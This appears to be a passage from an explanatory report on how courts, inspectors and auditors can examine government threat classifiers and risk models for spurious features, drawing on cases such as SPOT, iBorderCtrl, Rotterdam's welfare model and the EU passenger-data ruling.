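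Although a search is not a verdict, searching passengers because of a meal puts the burden on the people who eat it and treats them as suspects. A defender can point out that airports also search people at random, with no evidence against them, and few passengers feel wronged by that. But random searches spread the burden and accuse nobody.

### Reasonable suspicion in US law

American police may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the officer must be able to point to specific facts and may not rely on a hunch. The Supreme Court has never expressed reasonable suspicion as a percentage.

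In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents at Honolulu airport stopped a man who had paid $2,100 for two plane tickets from a roll of $20 bills. He had spent only 48 hours in Miami, although the round trip takes 20 hours. He had also used a name that did not match his telephone listing, seemed nervous and checked no bags. The court held that these facts together amounted to reasonable suspicion, although each could be innocent. They matched the agents' "drug courier profile", but the match neither strengthened nor weakened the government's case. The agent had to be able to state the facts and explain why they were suspicious.

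A passenger's choice of meal is specific enough for an officer to cite, but it can't justify a search by itself because it also describes a huge number of innocent people. The court rejected a stop for much the same reason in *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), where most of the facts fitted a very large category of ordinary travellers. A meal choice might still add a little weight to stronger facts, although a link to religion would raise separate constitutional objections.

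A score is harder to defend when the officer can report the number but not the facts behind it. The best precedent for relying on such a score is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which held that a trained dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has proved reliable in controlled tests. Nobody has to explain how the dog recognises the drug. The same reasoning could apply to a classifier that finds pistols in X-ray images, since an agency can test it by hiding pistols in suitcases, just as trainers hide drugs in cars. This kind of test is impossible for a classifier of intent, because testers cannot give a passenger a real intention to detect.

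The base rate also affects whether a feature can justify a search. In September 2025, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, the Supreme Court suspended an order that had barred immigration agents around Los Angeles from basing stops solely on apparent ethnicity, language, location and type of work. The majority gave no reasons, but Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, argued that such factors together could amount to reasonable suspicion. He relied partly on an estimate that about a tenth of the region's people were in the country illegally. The three dissenting justices objected that such factors describe a great many people who are there lawfully. If one airline passenger in a million is a threat, a feature would have to be about 110,000 times as common among threats as among harmless passengers for a tenth of the passengers who have it to be threats. The meal in the example is five times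 as common among threats as among harmless passengers.

Much of this law does not apply at the border, where officers may search luggage without any suspicion. A flag from the Automated Targeting System can therefore lead to a lawful search even if the reason for the flag is poor. Officers do need reasonable suspicion for some more intrusive steps, such as detaining a traveller for hours because they think he has swallowed drugs.

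### The European passenger-data ruling

European law regulates the screening itself as well as the search that follows. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking records for flights into and out of the Union to a national passenger information unit. The unit compares the records with databases and may also test them against "pre-determined criteria". A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly.

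On this reading, the meal order fails several requirements. The judges noted that booking data taken together can reveal dietary habits and health. They limited the open-ended "general remarks" field, where a meal request might otherwise appear, to listed details about children travelling alone. The court also held that the directive's ban on criteria based on religion covers indirect discrimination. A neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people of one religion at a particular disadvantage, so an agency could not defend its use of the meal order by showing that it had deleted religion from the data.

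Prediction alone would not justify using other features. Criteria must target people whom officials might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime connected with air travel, and must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour. Officials may consider how people prepare for and make their journeys, if the authorities' findings and experience suggest that such conduct points to an offence. Buying tickets with stolen cards would easily qualify, and the European Commission had cited a trafficking network that did this. It is less clear whether a bare correlation counts as a "finding". The authorities must also review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives.

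The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the criteria must be fixed in advance. Read narrowly, this permits a model that developers train once, inspect and then freeze, which McKendrick also recommends. But the court also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, human review may become pointless and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy. This objection applies equally to a frozen neural network and one that keeps learning. A short list of rules that a program had extracted from data could avoid both objections, though it would still have to meet the other requirements.

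Human review matters because most automated matches are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the systems had identified. The court held that screening could still be suitable, but that its suitability depends essentially on the review. A unit may pass a match to the police only if the reviewer finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion. A reviewer who has only an unexplained score therefore seems unable to pass the match on.

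A passenger who challenges a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, although officials need not reveal the criteria at the administrative stage. Once the case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. That exception could cover many of the cases in which a spurious feature would do the most damage.

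In February 2025 the same court considered what an adequate explanation contains, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The decision rests on the EU's general data protection law, which does not govern screening by passenger information units, so it offers them guidance at most. An agency could meet that standard by telling a passenger that the system would not have flagged him if he had ordered the regular meal. He would still not know why the system treated his meal as a sign of danger, but he would know enough to allege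 religious discrimination.

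## Who is allowed to examine these systems

An airline passenger who suspects that a classifier flagged him because of the meal he ordered can usually read only what the agency has published about the classifier. An inspector may be able to demand records, and the developer can see everything. Each person's access limits which spurious features they could find, whatever method they use.

### Five levels of access

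The table ranks five levels of access by how much an overseer could establish without taking the agency's word for it.

| Access | What it could expose | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | A suspicious input, such as a meal code that could stand in for religion | Whether the model uses it |
| Internal documents | A confound in how the agency collected or labelled its cases | Whether the model learned it |
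| Right to submit test cases | Reliance on a feature the overseer thinks to change | Why the feature went with the label, and anything she did not think of |
| Training data and outcomes | A feature that predicts who gets searched but not who carries contraband | Which of several associations the model uses |
| The model itself | Reliance on combinations of features, or on visual patterns that have no name | Whether the feature has any link to the threat |

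The order of the levels is rough, because a higher level does not always include the lower ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats access to documents and training data as a separate kind, called "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with all the weights of a model trained on the two-site clips might discover that it responds to grey floors, but she would need the clips, or a memo about who filmed them, to learn why.

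Outsiders cannot query SKYNET, but the leaked slides showed that analysts had chosen the extra couriers partly for their travel. Even unlimited queries could not have established this.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires, at minimum, the right to submit test cases, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited. A document may describe an earlier version of the system, or the version the developers meant to build.

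Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but argue they are not enough. They write mainly about commercial AI systems, but their reasons apply to threat classifiers too. There are far too many possible inputs to test. If each of the 39 items in an airline's booking record had only two possible values, there would be about 550 billion different bookings, and an auditor who tested 1,000 a second would need 17 years. Auditors therefore test the features they already suspect. If a meal matters only in combination with a certain route and a cash payment, changing the meal on an ordinary booking will not show that it matters.

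Testing a system with queries can also mislead an auditor. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the flaw in place. The auditor also sees only the final output, so if a separate filter cancels some of the model's flags, she may think the model never raised them.

An auditor who has the model itself can calculate, in one backward pass through the network, how a small change to each pixel of an image would alter the score. Someone who can only submit images would need about a million queries to estimate the same numbers for a million-pixel image. An auditor with access to the network's internal values can also test whether a program can recover a personal trait from them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' politics. If no program can recover a user's politics from the internal values, that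 is stronger evidence against the bias than a set of unbiased answers. An auditor could test a threat classifier for religion in the same way, but the result would depend on how good her program was, and she would need to know the religion of some passengers, which the agency may never have recorded.

### The case for secrecy

If an agency announces that it flags tickets bought in cash the day before departure, an attacker can pay by card a week earlier. Disclosing a criterion may also expose its source. If a rule names one small travel agency, the members of a network may be able to work out which of them was the informant.

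The first argument is stronger for some features than for others, since an attacker can change a meal order far more easily than the weight of a bomb. Publishing a spurious feature barely reduces security, because the feature did not help find attackers anyway. But an agency can't use this to decide what to publish, because it does not know which of its features are spurious, and if it did, it should remove them.

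American courts have mostly accepted secrecy in cases about traveller screening. Edward Hasbrouck, a travel writer, sued CBP in 2010 for its records about him, including those in the Automated Targeting System. In 2012 a federal judge ruled largely for the agency, letting it rely on Privacy Act exemptions issued after he made his requests. The privacy group EPIC sued CBP in 2014, and in 2017 a judge ruled that the agency could withhold details that might help people evade the law. Litigation over the Hurricane Score was more successful, and produced the records behind the claim that the score used a person's existing level of supervision.

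The usual reply to the case for secrecy is that people with security clearances can examine what the public cannot. Casper and colleagues describe ways to do this without leaks. Auditors can analyze a model remotely without being able to copy it, develop tests on a mock version and submit them to be run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, where the secrets are at least as dangerous. Auditors would be bound by confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as financial auditors already are.

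This seems a good answer to the security argument, but it leaves the passenger no better informed and requires the agency to give the auditor access.

### Cleared auditors in practice

The law entitles the DHS inspector general to see almost all of the department's records. In March 2026 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. His letter, attached to one from Senator Gary Peters, lists 11 refusals, two of which concern the screening of travellers. CBP would not give his staff access to TECS, a database used in border screening. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) refused direct access to Secure Flight, its system for checking airline passengers before they fly. TSA supplied extracts instead, but the auditors could not validate them.

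A data extract can hide a spurious feature even if every record in it is correct. If it contains only the passengers a system flagged, an auditor can calculate precision but not the false alarm rate for people who order a certain meal, because she cannot count those who ordered it and were not flagged.

The department's general counsel replied that the inspector general had to justify his requests further, and suggested that he wanted unlimited, real-time access to every system. Cuffari denied asking for that. The law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security restrict or stop an audit to protect national security if she gives written reasons, which then go to Congress. Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. But the secretary had recently asked for a list of all his pending work so she could consider whether to end any of it.

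Even a completed audit may not reach the people who could act on it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a test in which undercover investigators tried to get simulated weapons past airport screeners. The department classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 named people, who did not include the head of TSA, the agency that would have had to fix the problem.

The inspector general's 2026 audit of airport face recognition went further, but the public version leaves out the most important results. These cameras check whether travellers match their identity documents, so they are not threat classifiers, but the same secrecy rules apply to both. The DHS Office of Inspector General announced the audit in January 2025 (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) and published it in September 2026. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope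 and Ladun, 2026) reports that the detailed findings are classified. The audit's own wording is narrower, as quoted in a critical blog post, *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). It states that further details on "this part of our audit" are "classified or otherwise not available for public release".

The unpublished part of the audit covers secret tests of whether the technology catches false documents and persons of interest, so the published audit omits how often it missed them. According to Bureaucracy Times, the tests led to six recommendations, and TSA rejected one. The findings on data handling are public. One is that a vendor could extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge, which *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) also reported.

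The department has published its own favourable results. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes tests with more than 1,600 volunteers. Trials with volunteers are a poor guide to how the system handles someone trying to defeat it, which the secret tests measured. A staff report by the federal privacy board, PCLOB (2025), had found too little performance data from airports for a full analysis.

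### The American rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its operators, build in a fail-safe and offer an appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Many law enforcement and biometric uses are presumed high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular use is not. As Froude notes, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the safeguards.

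Testing and impact assessments could expose a spurious feature if the agency did them well. But the memorandum dropped an explicit 2024 requirement to check for differences in performance between demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Comparing performance between groups is one of the simpler ways to notice that a feature is acting as a proxy.

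The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems. American law defines these broadly as systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or codebreaking, along with those that handle certain classified information. The memorandum would therefore not cover a programme like SKYNET.

### Counting the department's systems

Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. DHS published its 2025 inventory in January 2026. Reports of the total differ because Hendrix counted every entry, whereas FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted only active uses.

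| January 2026 inventory | High-impact | Not high-impact | Presumed high-impact, then reclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 55 | 134 | 49 | 238 |
| Active uses only | 51 | 108 | 46 | 205 |

The same distinction probably explains why published totals for 2024 differ. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* gives 158 active uses, and New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* gives 198 known ones.

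These counts don't include everything the department runs, because the inventory covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses. The inspector general also found in 2025 that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including a face recognition system, as Nextgov reported. The inventory can also overcount. Congress's audit office, GAO, checked two cybersecurity entries in an earlier inventory and found that one was not AI.

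The 49 reclassified uses matter most for oversight, because reclassification removes the duty to apply the safeguards. One of them is ELITE, a tool that helps ICE find the addresses of people it may want to arrest. The department said it reclassified ELITE because the tool only extracts addresses, which officers then check.

Hendrix found that more than 80 per cent of the risk-management fields in the January inventory were empty. The real gap is smaller, because only 55 of the 238 uses, or 23 per cent, had to meet the safeguards, and the rest could legitimately have left most of those fields blank. Individual entries are better evidence of missing safeguards. ICE was already using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app that the department rated high-impact, but had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

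The department posted a revised inventory, dated 12 June 2026, in July, three months after the deadline for the safeguards. According to FedScoop, the department generally filled in the missing fields for high-impact uses and reclassified one TSA tool as high-impact. But CBP downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a system from the safeguards, although the reader had been operating since September 2025.

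GAO had reported in February that the inventory contained the required information. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. According to EconoTimes, much of the difference arose because GAO checked whether the fields contained information, while the critics asked whether a reader could judge a system's risks from it. In Mobile Fortify's revised entry, for example, the department answered a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It published no results or error rate. An entry like this can be complete without giving a reader any way to find a spurious feature.

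The department also revised its internal AI directive, effective September 2026. The rules still prohibit improper use of AI for large-scale monitoring or for predicting people's emotions or future behaviour. But the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including those prohibitions, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but critics told Wilkinson that they need no independent review or public notice and never expire. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services to monitor a million people and identify potential crime before it happens. ICE said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

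The directive also requires the department to share its models across government and to publish code as open source. Publishing the code would give outsiders access they have never had. Sharing the models creates a risk, because a model that one agency tested on seaport cargo may rely on features that are spurious at another agency's land border.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act would not apply to a gait detector that an intelligence service runs only to protect national security, but it would apply if the police used the same detector to investigate crime.

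The Act treats many police and border systems as high-risk, including lie detectors and tools that assess whether a traveller is a security risk. Their developers will have to document them, manage the quality of their training data and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. The EU's own large border and visa databases have until the end of 2030 if they were in service early enough. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict from a profile or personality traits alone that a person will commit a crime.

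The Act gives regulators close to the highest level of access in the table. They can demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing, and they can get the source code if they need it and other checks were insufficient. When a police or border authority has built the system itself, the documents stay on its premises and only officials with the right clearance may see them, much as Casper and colleagues suggest. The public gets less information than in the United States, because police and border systems are listed in a closed section of the EU's register. European passengers do, however, have the separate rights set out in the passenger-data ruling.

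### iBorderCtrl

Before it wrote these rules, the EU put €4.5 million into a border lie detector called iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with trials planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before a trip, a traveller would sit at a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly accompany lying and scored each answer. Border guards would then see the result along with other checks, such as fingerprints.

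The developers, a team at Manchester Metropolitan University, described their early experiment in a 2018 conference paper. Thirty-two people acted out a border interview after being told whether to lie or tell the truth, and the system classified about three-quarters of the test material correctly. If that meant 24 of the 32 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 89 per cent. The group also had more men than women and more white Europeans than people of Asian or Arab background, so the developers could say little about how the system would treat many people who cross Europe's borders.

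The deceptive volunteers were following instructions, as in the experiment with the roll of money, so the system may have learned to detect acting. One of the developers told New Scientist that she expected to reach 85 per cent accuracy. If that rate applied to honest travellers, the system would wrongly flag 150,000 of every million.

Psychologists who study lying objected to the premise as well as the sample. Bruno Verschuere of the University of Amsterdam said that such facial movements reveal nothing about whether someone is lying. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered all 16 questions truthfully. It judged four of her answers to be lies, though one person's test does not establish an error rate. She learned the result only later, by using her right to request her personal data, which shows how little a traveller could have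 learned at the checkpoint.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents in 2018, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU's research agency withheld most of them, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. Breyer sued, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had been wrong to withhold some material, such as general discussion of whether such systems are lawful and ethical. The court let the agency withhold details of the technology, reasoning that the public could debate the project from its published results. Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023.

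The agency was therefore restricting access to a publicly funded system mainly to protect trade secrets, not security. The most damaging evidence, that the system had learned from 32 volunteers, came from a paper that the developers had published themselves. But the paper could not show what the system had learned from their faces. An outsider would have needed the recordings or the model to find that out.

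### Rotterdam

Outsiders have rarely obtained a government risk model along with its training data, but journalists obtained both in the Dutch city of Rotterdam, for a welfare model rather than a threat classifier. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and investigated those near the top.

The city's own audit office was the first to warn, in 2021, that the model could be biased, partly because it used people's command of Dutch, which can be a proxy for a migrant background. The city suspended the model that year. The audit office had examined how the city designed and governed the system, and it identified a suspicious feature without measuring the effect on anyone's score.

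Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked authorities across Europe for such models, but most refused. Rotterdam released its code, and the journalists also obtained the model and its data, which they analysed with the magazine WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 attributes of each person. The city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations.

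The journalists learned something different from each kind of access. They altered the attributes of typical recipients, scored them again, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise a person's score. The list of attributes showed that the model also used caseworkers' opinions, including remarks about a person's appearance. When the city prepared these opinions for the model, it reduced some of them to whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism counted the same. Someone testing the finished model with ready-made inputs would have had no reason to suspect this.

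The training data showed that the label did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a complicated form. The people investigated were also a poor sample of everyone on welfare, since some investigations had begun with random selection but others with anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. Very few of the people in the data were young, so whatever the model learned about young people came from a handful of cases.

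Critics of Rotterdam's model had advantages that critics of a threat classifier would lack. The city had thousands of known cases, and an investigator could check a suspicion against bank statements and rent contracts. The city also faced no attackers, although it feared that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. By the time the journalists published their findings, the city had stopped using the model more than a year earlier.

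## Tests that could reveal a spurious feature

An agency with seven known cases can barely measure its classifier's miss rate, but it has plenty of harmless people to study for false alarms. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal from the people the classifier wrongly flags, even if she has no attackers to test it on.

Suppose she suspects that a classifier raises more false alarms about travellers who wear religious head coverings than about other travellers. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, she needs roughly this many people in each group:

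n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap where none exists to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. She needs 7.84 × 0.0247 / 0.000025, or about 7,700 people in each group, to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1.0 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent. She would expect about 77 false alarms in one group and 116 in the other. If 2 per cent of travellers wear such head coverings, an airport with 55,000 passengers a day would have enough of these travellers in a week.

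She does not have to confirm that each person is harmless. If one traveller in a million is a threat, her 15,400 people will include 0.015 threats on average, so practically every flag is a false alarm. She cannot compare detection rates in a similar way, because she would need about 200 known threats in each group to tell a rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent.

The formula assumes that she counts each person only once. A classifier tends to treat a commuter the same way every morning, so 7,700 trips by 400 commuters contain much less information than one trip each by 7,700 people.

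A gap would prove that the classifier flags harmless members of one group more often, at that place and in that period. It would not prove that the classifier responds to head coverings, because the people who wear them might mostly take evening flights, when the light is poor. It also would not prove that the feature is spurious, because a load detector working as intended could flag one group more often if its members carry heavier luggage. Equal rates prove even less, because a spurious feature can affect every group equally. The grey-floor rule from the two-site clips, for example, would flag everyone at the new checkpoint, whatever they wore.

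### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test can show what the classifier responds to. For a model that scores bookings, the auditor takes 10,000 real records, copies each one with only a special meal added, scores both versions and counts how many bookings cross the threshold in each direction. If adding the meal pushes 60 bookings over the threshold and drops 2 below it, the model responds to the meal. Chance is unlikely to explain the changes, because most fixed models give the same record the same score every time. The auditor needs only permission to submit test cases and a supply of realistic records.

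Changing a field in a passenger's record to see whether the score changes can miss a proxy. If an auditor changes the recorded religion but leaves the name, meal and destination alone, the score may stay the same because the model was using those instead. If she changes all of them, the record may describe a passenger who could not exist, and its score would be poor evidence about real passengers. Like an importance score, this test shows what the model relies on, not whether people who order the meal are more dangerous.

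With cameras, she can compare each person at two sites instead of pairing records. She has 100 volunteers walk past a camera at site A and another at a site with a different floor, wearing the same clothes both times, with half of them visiting site A first. If the classifier flags far more of them at site A, something about the site is responsible. This test would expose the grey-floor rule without any known threats, although she would need further tests to separate the effect of the floor from that of the camera's height.

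### New places, dates and people

A randomly chosen held-out set has the same confounds as the training data. To avoid this, an auditor can hold out a whole site, a whole year or every recording of certain people. Every threat clip comes from site A, so holding out that site would leave no threats to learn from. But the auditor can still run the finished model on recordings of harmless people at a new site.

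In the original clips, the site rule flagged 10 of the 100 harmless people. Suppose it flags the first five harmless volunteers at the new checkpoint. If the old rate still applied, the probability would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Five volunteers are enough to show that something is wrong, but not to identify the cause.

Testing a classifier on data from later dates can expose a feature that no longer predicts threats, such as a nationality after a network has begun to recruit elsewhere. This requires known cases from the later period, unless the failure also causes false alarms. Testing on people who weren't in the training data can reveal that a model has memorised individuals, but it can't reveal a confound such as the props in *The Liar's Walk*.

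All these tests miss a confound that is present everywhere. If an agency films its known cases with one make of camera at every site, holding out sites will not show whether the model relies on the camera. An auditor can test a finished model in a new place if the agency allows it, but she needs the training records and the means to retrain the model if she wants to hold out part of the original data.

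### Removing a feature and retraining

With the same access, she can remove a suspect feature, retrain the model and compare the results. In the two-site example, she blanks out the floor and any other sign of the site, so that the new model has to use the jacket. The score on the original test falls from 95 to 90 per cent. This drop alone doesn't show whether the floor is spurious, because removing a genuine feature would also lower the score. At the new checkpoint, however, the old model flags everyone, while the new one flags one harmless person in ten. If removing a feature makes a model worse on the old data but better on new data, the feature is probably spurious.

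If removing the travel agent from the input does not lower the score, the model may not have relied on that feature, or it may be using the route that usually goes with that agent instead.

The auditor can also delete the part of the data that the model is supposed to use. She erases the people from the clips and trains a model on the empty floors and walls that remain. This model should do no better than guessing, but here it would score 95 per cent. She needs to know where in the picture a genuine cue would be, but she does not need to suspect the floor. She cannot run an equivalent test on booking records, because nobody can say which columns contain a passenger's intentions.

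### Shuffling the labels

Another test measures how well the training procedure does when there is nothing to learn. The auditor reassigns the labels at random, repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of features, and records the score. She does this perhaps 1,000 times. The score with the real labels should be better than nearly all the scores with random labels.

An agency might search 100,000 common traits for those shared by all seven known cases. After the labels are shuffled, the seven "threats" are seven random people, and the search still finds about 22 traits that they all share. If the real cases yielded 25, the agency has little reason to believe that any of those traits indicates a threat. The test also catches the common mistake of choosing features using all the cases and then holding some out for testing.

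Shuffling all the labels does not catch a confound such as the site, because it breaks the link between the label and the site along with every other link. Models trained on the shuffled clips score about 50 per cent, so the site rule's 95 per cent looks excellent. The auditor can instead shuffle the labels only within each site. Site A keeps its 100 threat labels and 10 harmless ones, but they are assigned to its clips at random, which removes the link between the label and the jacket while keeping the link between the label and the site. Models trained on these clips will also score about 95 per cent, so the original model's score is no evidence that it learned anything beyond the site. The auditor can run this test only if someone recorded where each clip came from and she thought to check.

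### Role players and random searches

An agency can create test cases by sending volunteers through a checkpoint with hidden objects. To separate the effect of the object from the effect of the volunteers' acting, it can give half of them a sealed bag containing a simulated weapon and the other half a bag of the same weight and size containing something harmless. Neither the volunteers nor the screeners know which bags contain the weapon, so if the two groups are flagged at rates that differ by more than chance, the contents must be the cause. The test measures how well a system detects objects that someone has thought to hide, not how well it detects intent.

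In another test, officers search flagged travellers and a random sample of travellers equally thoroughly, without knowing who belongs to which group, and the agency compares what they find. The random searches provide evidence about people nobody suspected, which is missing from labels based on suspicion. Only an agency with the power to search can run this test, and it puts a burden on people chosen at random.

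This design also fails when threats are very rare. If one passenger in a million is a threat, a random sample of 70,000 will contain an average of 0.07 threats. The agency has to count something more common, such as drugs or false documents, and the result then shows how well the system finds drugs or false documents.

### SPOT

TSA, the American airport screening agency, took part in a large test of this kind, which examined the Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. SPOT relied on human officers rather than a trained model, but the same questions apply because the officers added up points for a fixed list of indicators and acted when the total passed a threshold, as a simple classifier does.

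TSA tested SPOT in 2003 and 2004 to see whether airports could run it, but did not measure whether it worked. The national programme began in fiscal year 2007. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and cost about $200 million a year, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). Officers worked in pairs and observed the average passenger for less than 30 seconds. Anyone whose score reached the first threshold received a pat-down, a bag search and "casual conversation", which together took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if the score was higher or if they discovered something such as a false passport.

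The list contained 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like. TSA kept it secret until The Intercept published a leaked copy in 2015. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms earned one point each, a rigid posture two, and appearing to be in disguise three. An apparent married couple lost two points if both were over 55. *Bad Trip* (2017), a report by the ACLU, which sued for TSA's records, notes that passengers could earn points both for avoiding eye contact and for staring with wide eyes. Scoring opposite signs makes it easy for an officer to find points for someone he already suspects, though both signs can be informative if calm people show neither. A former SPOT manager told The Intercept that virtually every passenger would show several of the behaviours.

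Officers applied the list differently. Of 25 whom GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some behaviours differently. Across 49 airports, officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers took part in no referrals in two years. The airport explained more of this variation than anything GAO knew about the officers. TSA suggested that airports have different passengers, which is plausible, but it could not supply comparable data. It planned to have several officers score the same video, so that they would all be judging the same passengers. A trained model would pass that test because it gives the same video the same score, but if it had been trained on these officers' referrals, it would have learned from their inconsistent judgements.

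### The government's validation study

In May 2010 GAO concluded that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide before validating its scientific basis. It also found that the programme's database could hold only eight behaviours per passenger and lacked basic checks for errors, so nobody could reliably use it to link behaviours to outcomes. GAO recommended that independent experts review a validation study that a contractor was running for the Department of Homeland Security.

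The contractor published that study in April 2011. It counted passengers as high-risk if they had false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if police arrested them. Few of these outcomes have any evident connection with an attack on an aircraft.

One part of the study examined 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010 and found that 14 of 41 indicators were associated with a high-risk outcome. GAO considered the data unreliable but repeated the analysis on the full set of referrals to check the method. It found that 18 indicators were associated with a high-risk outcome and 20 were associated with a lower chance of at least one of the outcomes.

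The 20 negative results are weaker evidence against those signs than they appear, because SPOT had already selected everyone in the data. Suppose passengers with one weak sign carry false documents twice as often as average, passengers with one strong sign carry them ten times as often, and officers refer anyone who shows either. Everyone referred without the weak sign then has the strong one. Among those referred, the weak sign will therefore be associated with fewer false documents, although it doubles the chance of them among passengers in general. For the same reason, the positive results show only that some signs did better than others on the list. To find out whether a sign works better than choosing passengers at random, the study needed passengers whom SPOT had not selected.

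In the other part of the study, which ran for 11 months at 43 airports, officers screened 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen by SPOT's procedures. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured, and a department official told Congress that the figure was nine. This is the right kind of comparison, and a ratio of nine would be impressive if the two groups had differed only in how officers chose them.

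The passengers chosen by SPOT and those chosen at random differed in several other ways, most importantly in their points. A passenger chosen by SPOT began the screening with enough points for a referral, while one chosen at random began with few or none, yet both needed the same total before officers called the police. Randomly chosen passengers therefore had to gain more points during the screening before they could be arrested.

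Suppose that 1 per cent of passengers in both groups have an outstanding warrant, and that police check 14 per cent of the passengers SPOT selects but only 1 per cent of those chosen at random. For every 10,000 passengers in each group, police would arrest 14 of SPOT's and 1 of the others. SPOT would look 14 times as good as chance even if its officers had no ability to pick out wanted people. The actual arrests fit this explanation. Every randomly chosen passenger whom police arrested had false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, whereas most of SPOT's arrests were for other reasons, such as warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct.

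The officers also knew which passengers had been chosen at random, and may have searched them less carefully. TSA let local managers decide whether their airports took part and when they collected data. It also added 18 airports late because the random sample was too small. As a result, 61 per cent of the random passengers came from July to September 2010, compared with 33 per cent of the SPOT passengers, and the mix of travellers changes with the season. Some officers did not choose at random. At one airport they called out numbers that came into their heads, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check for such problems, nine of them in the last two months.

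GAO fairly judged the comparison inconclusive, but the comparison does not show that SPOT was useless. According to a note in GAO's report, SPOT was only "slightly more likely" to find false documents and prohibited items when arrests are left out. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum ratio of four, but the public version of the report omits the detailed results. Better designs were available at little extra cost. One expert on the study's advisory committee suggested having some officers choose the passengers and others screen them. GAO suggested calling the police for either group only when officers found a serious prohibited or illegal item.

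In a small study of a similar programme in another country, passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to face further questioning. The two groups also differed in physical appearance, so the researchers repeated the comparison with passengers who looked similar to the chosen ones, and the difference in questioning disappeared. They concluded that the original difference was "more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

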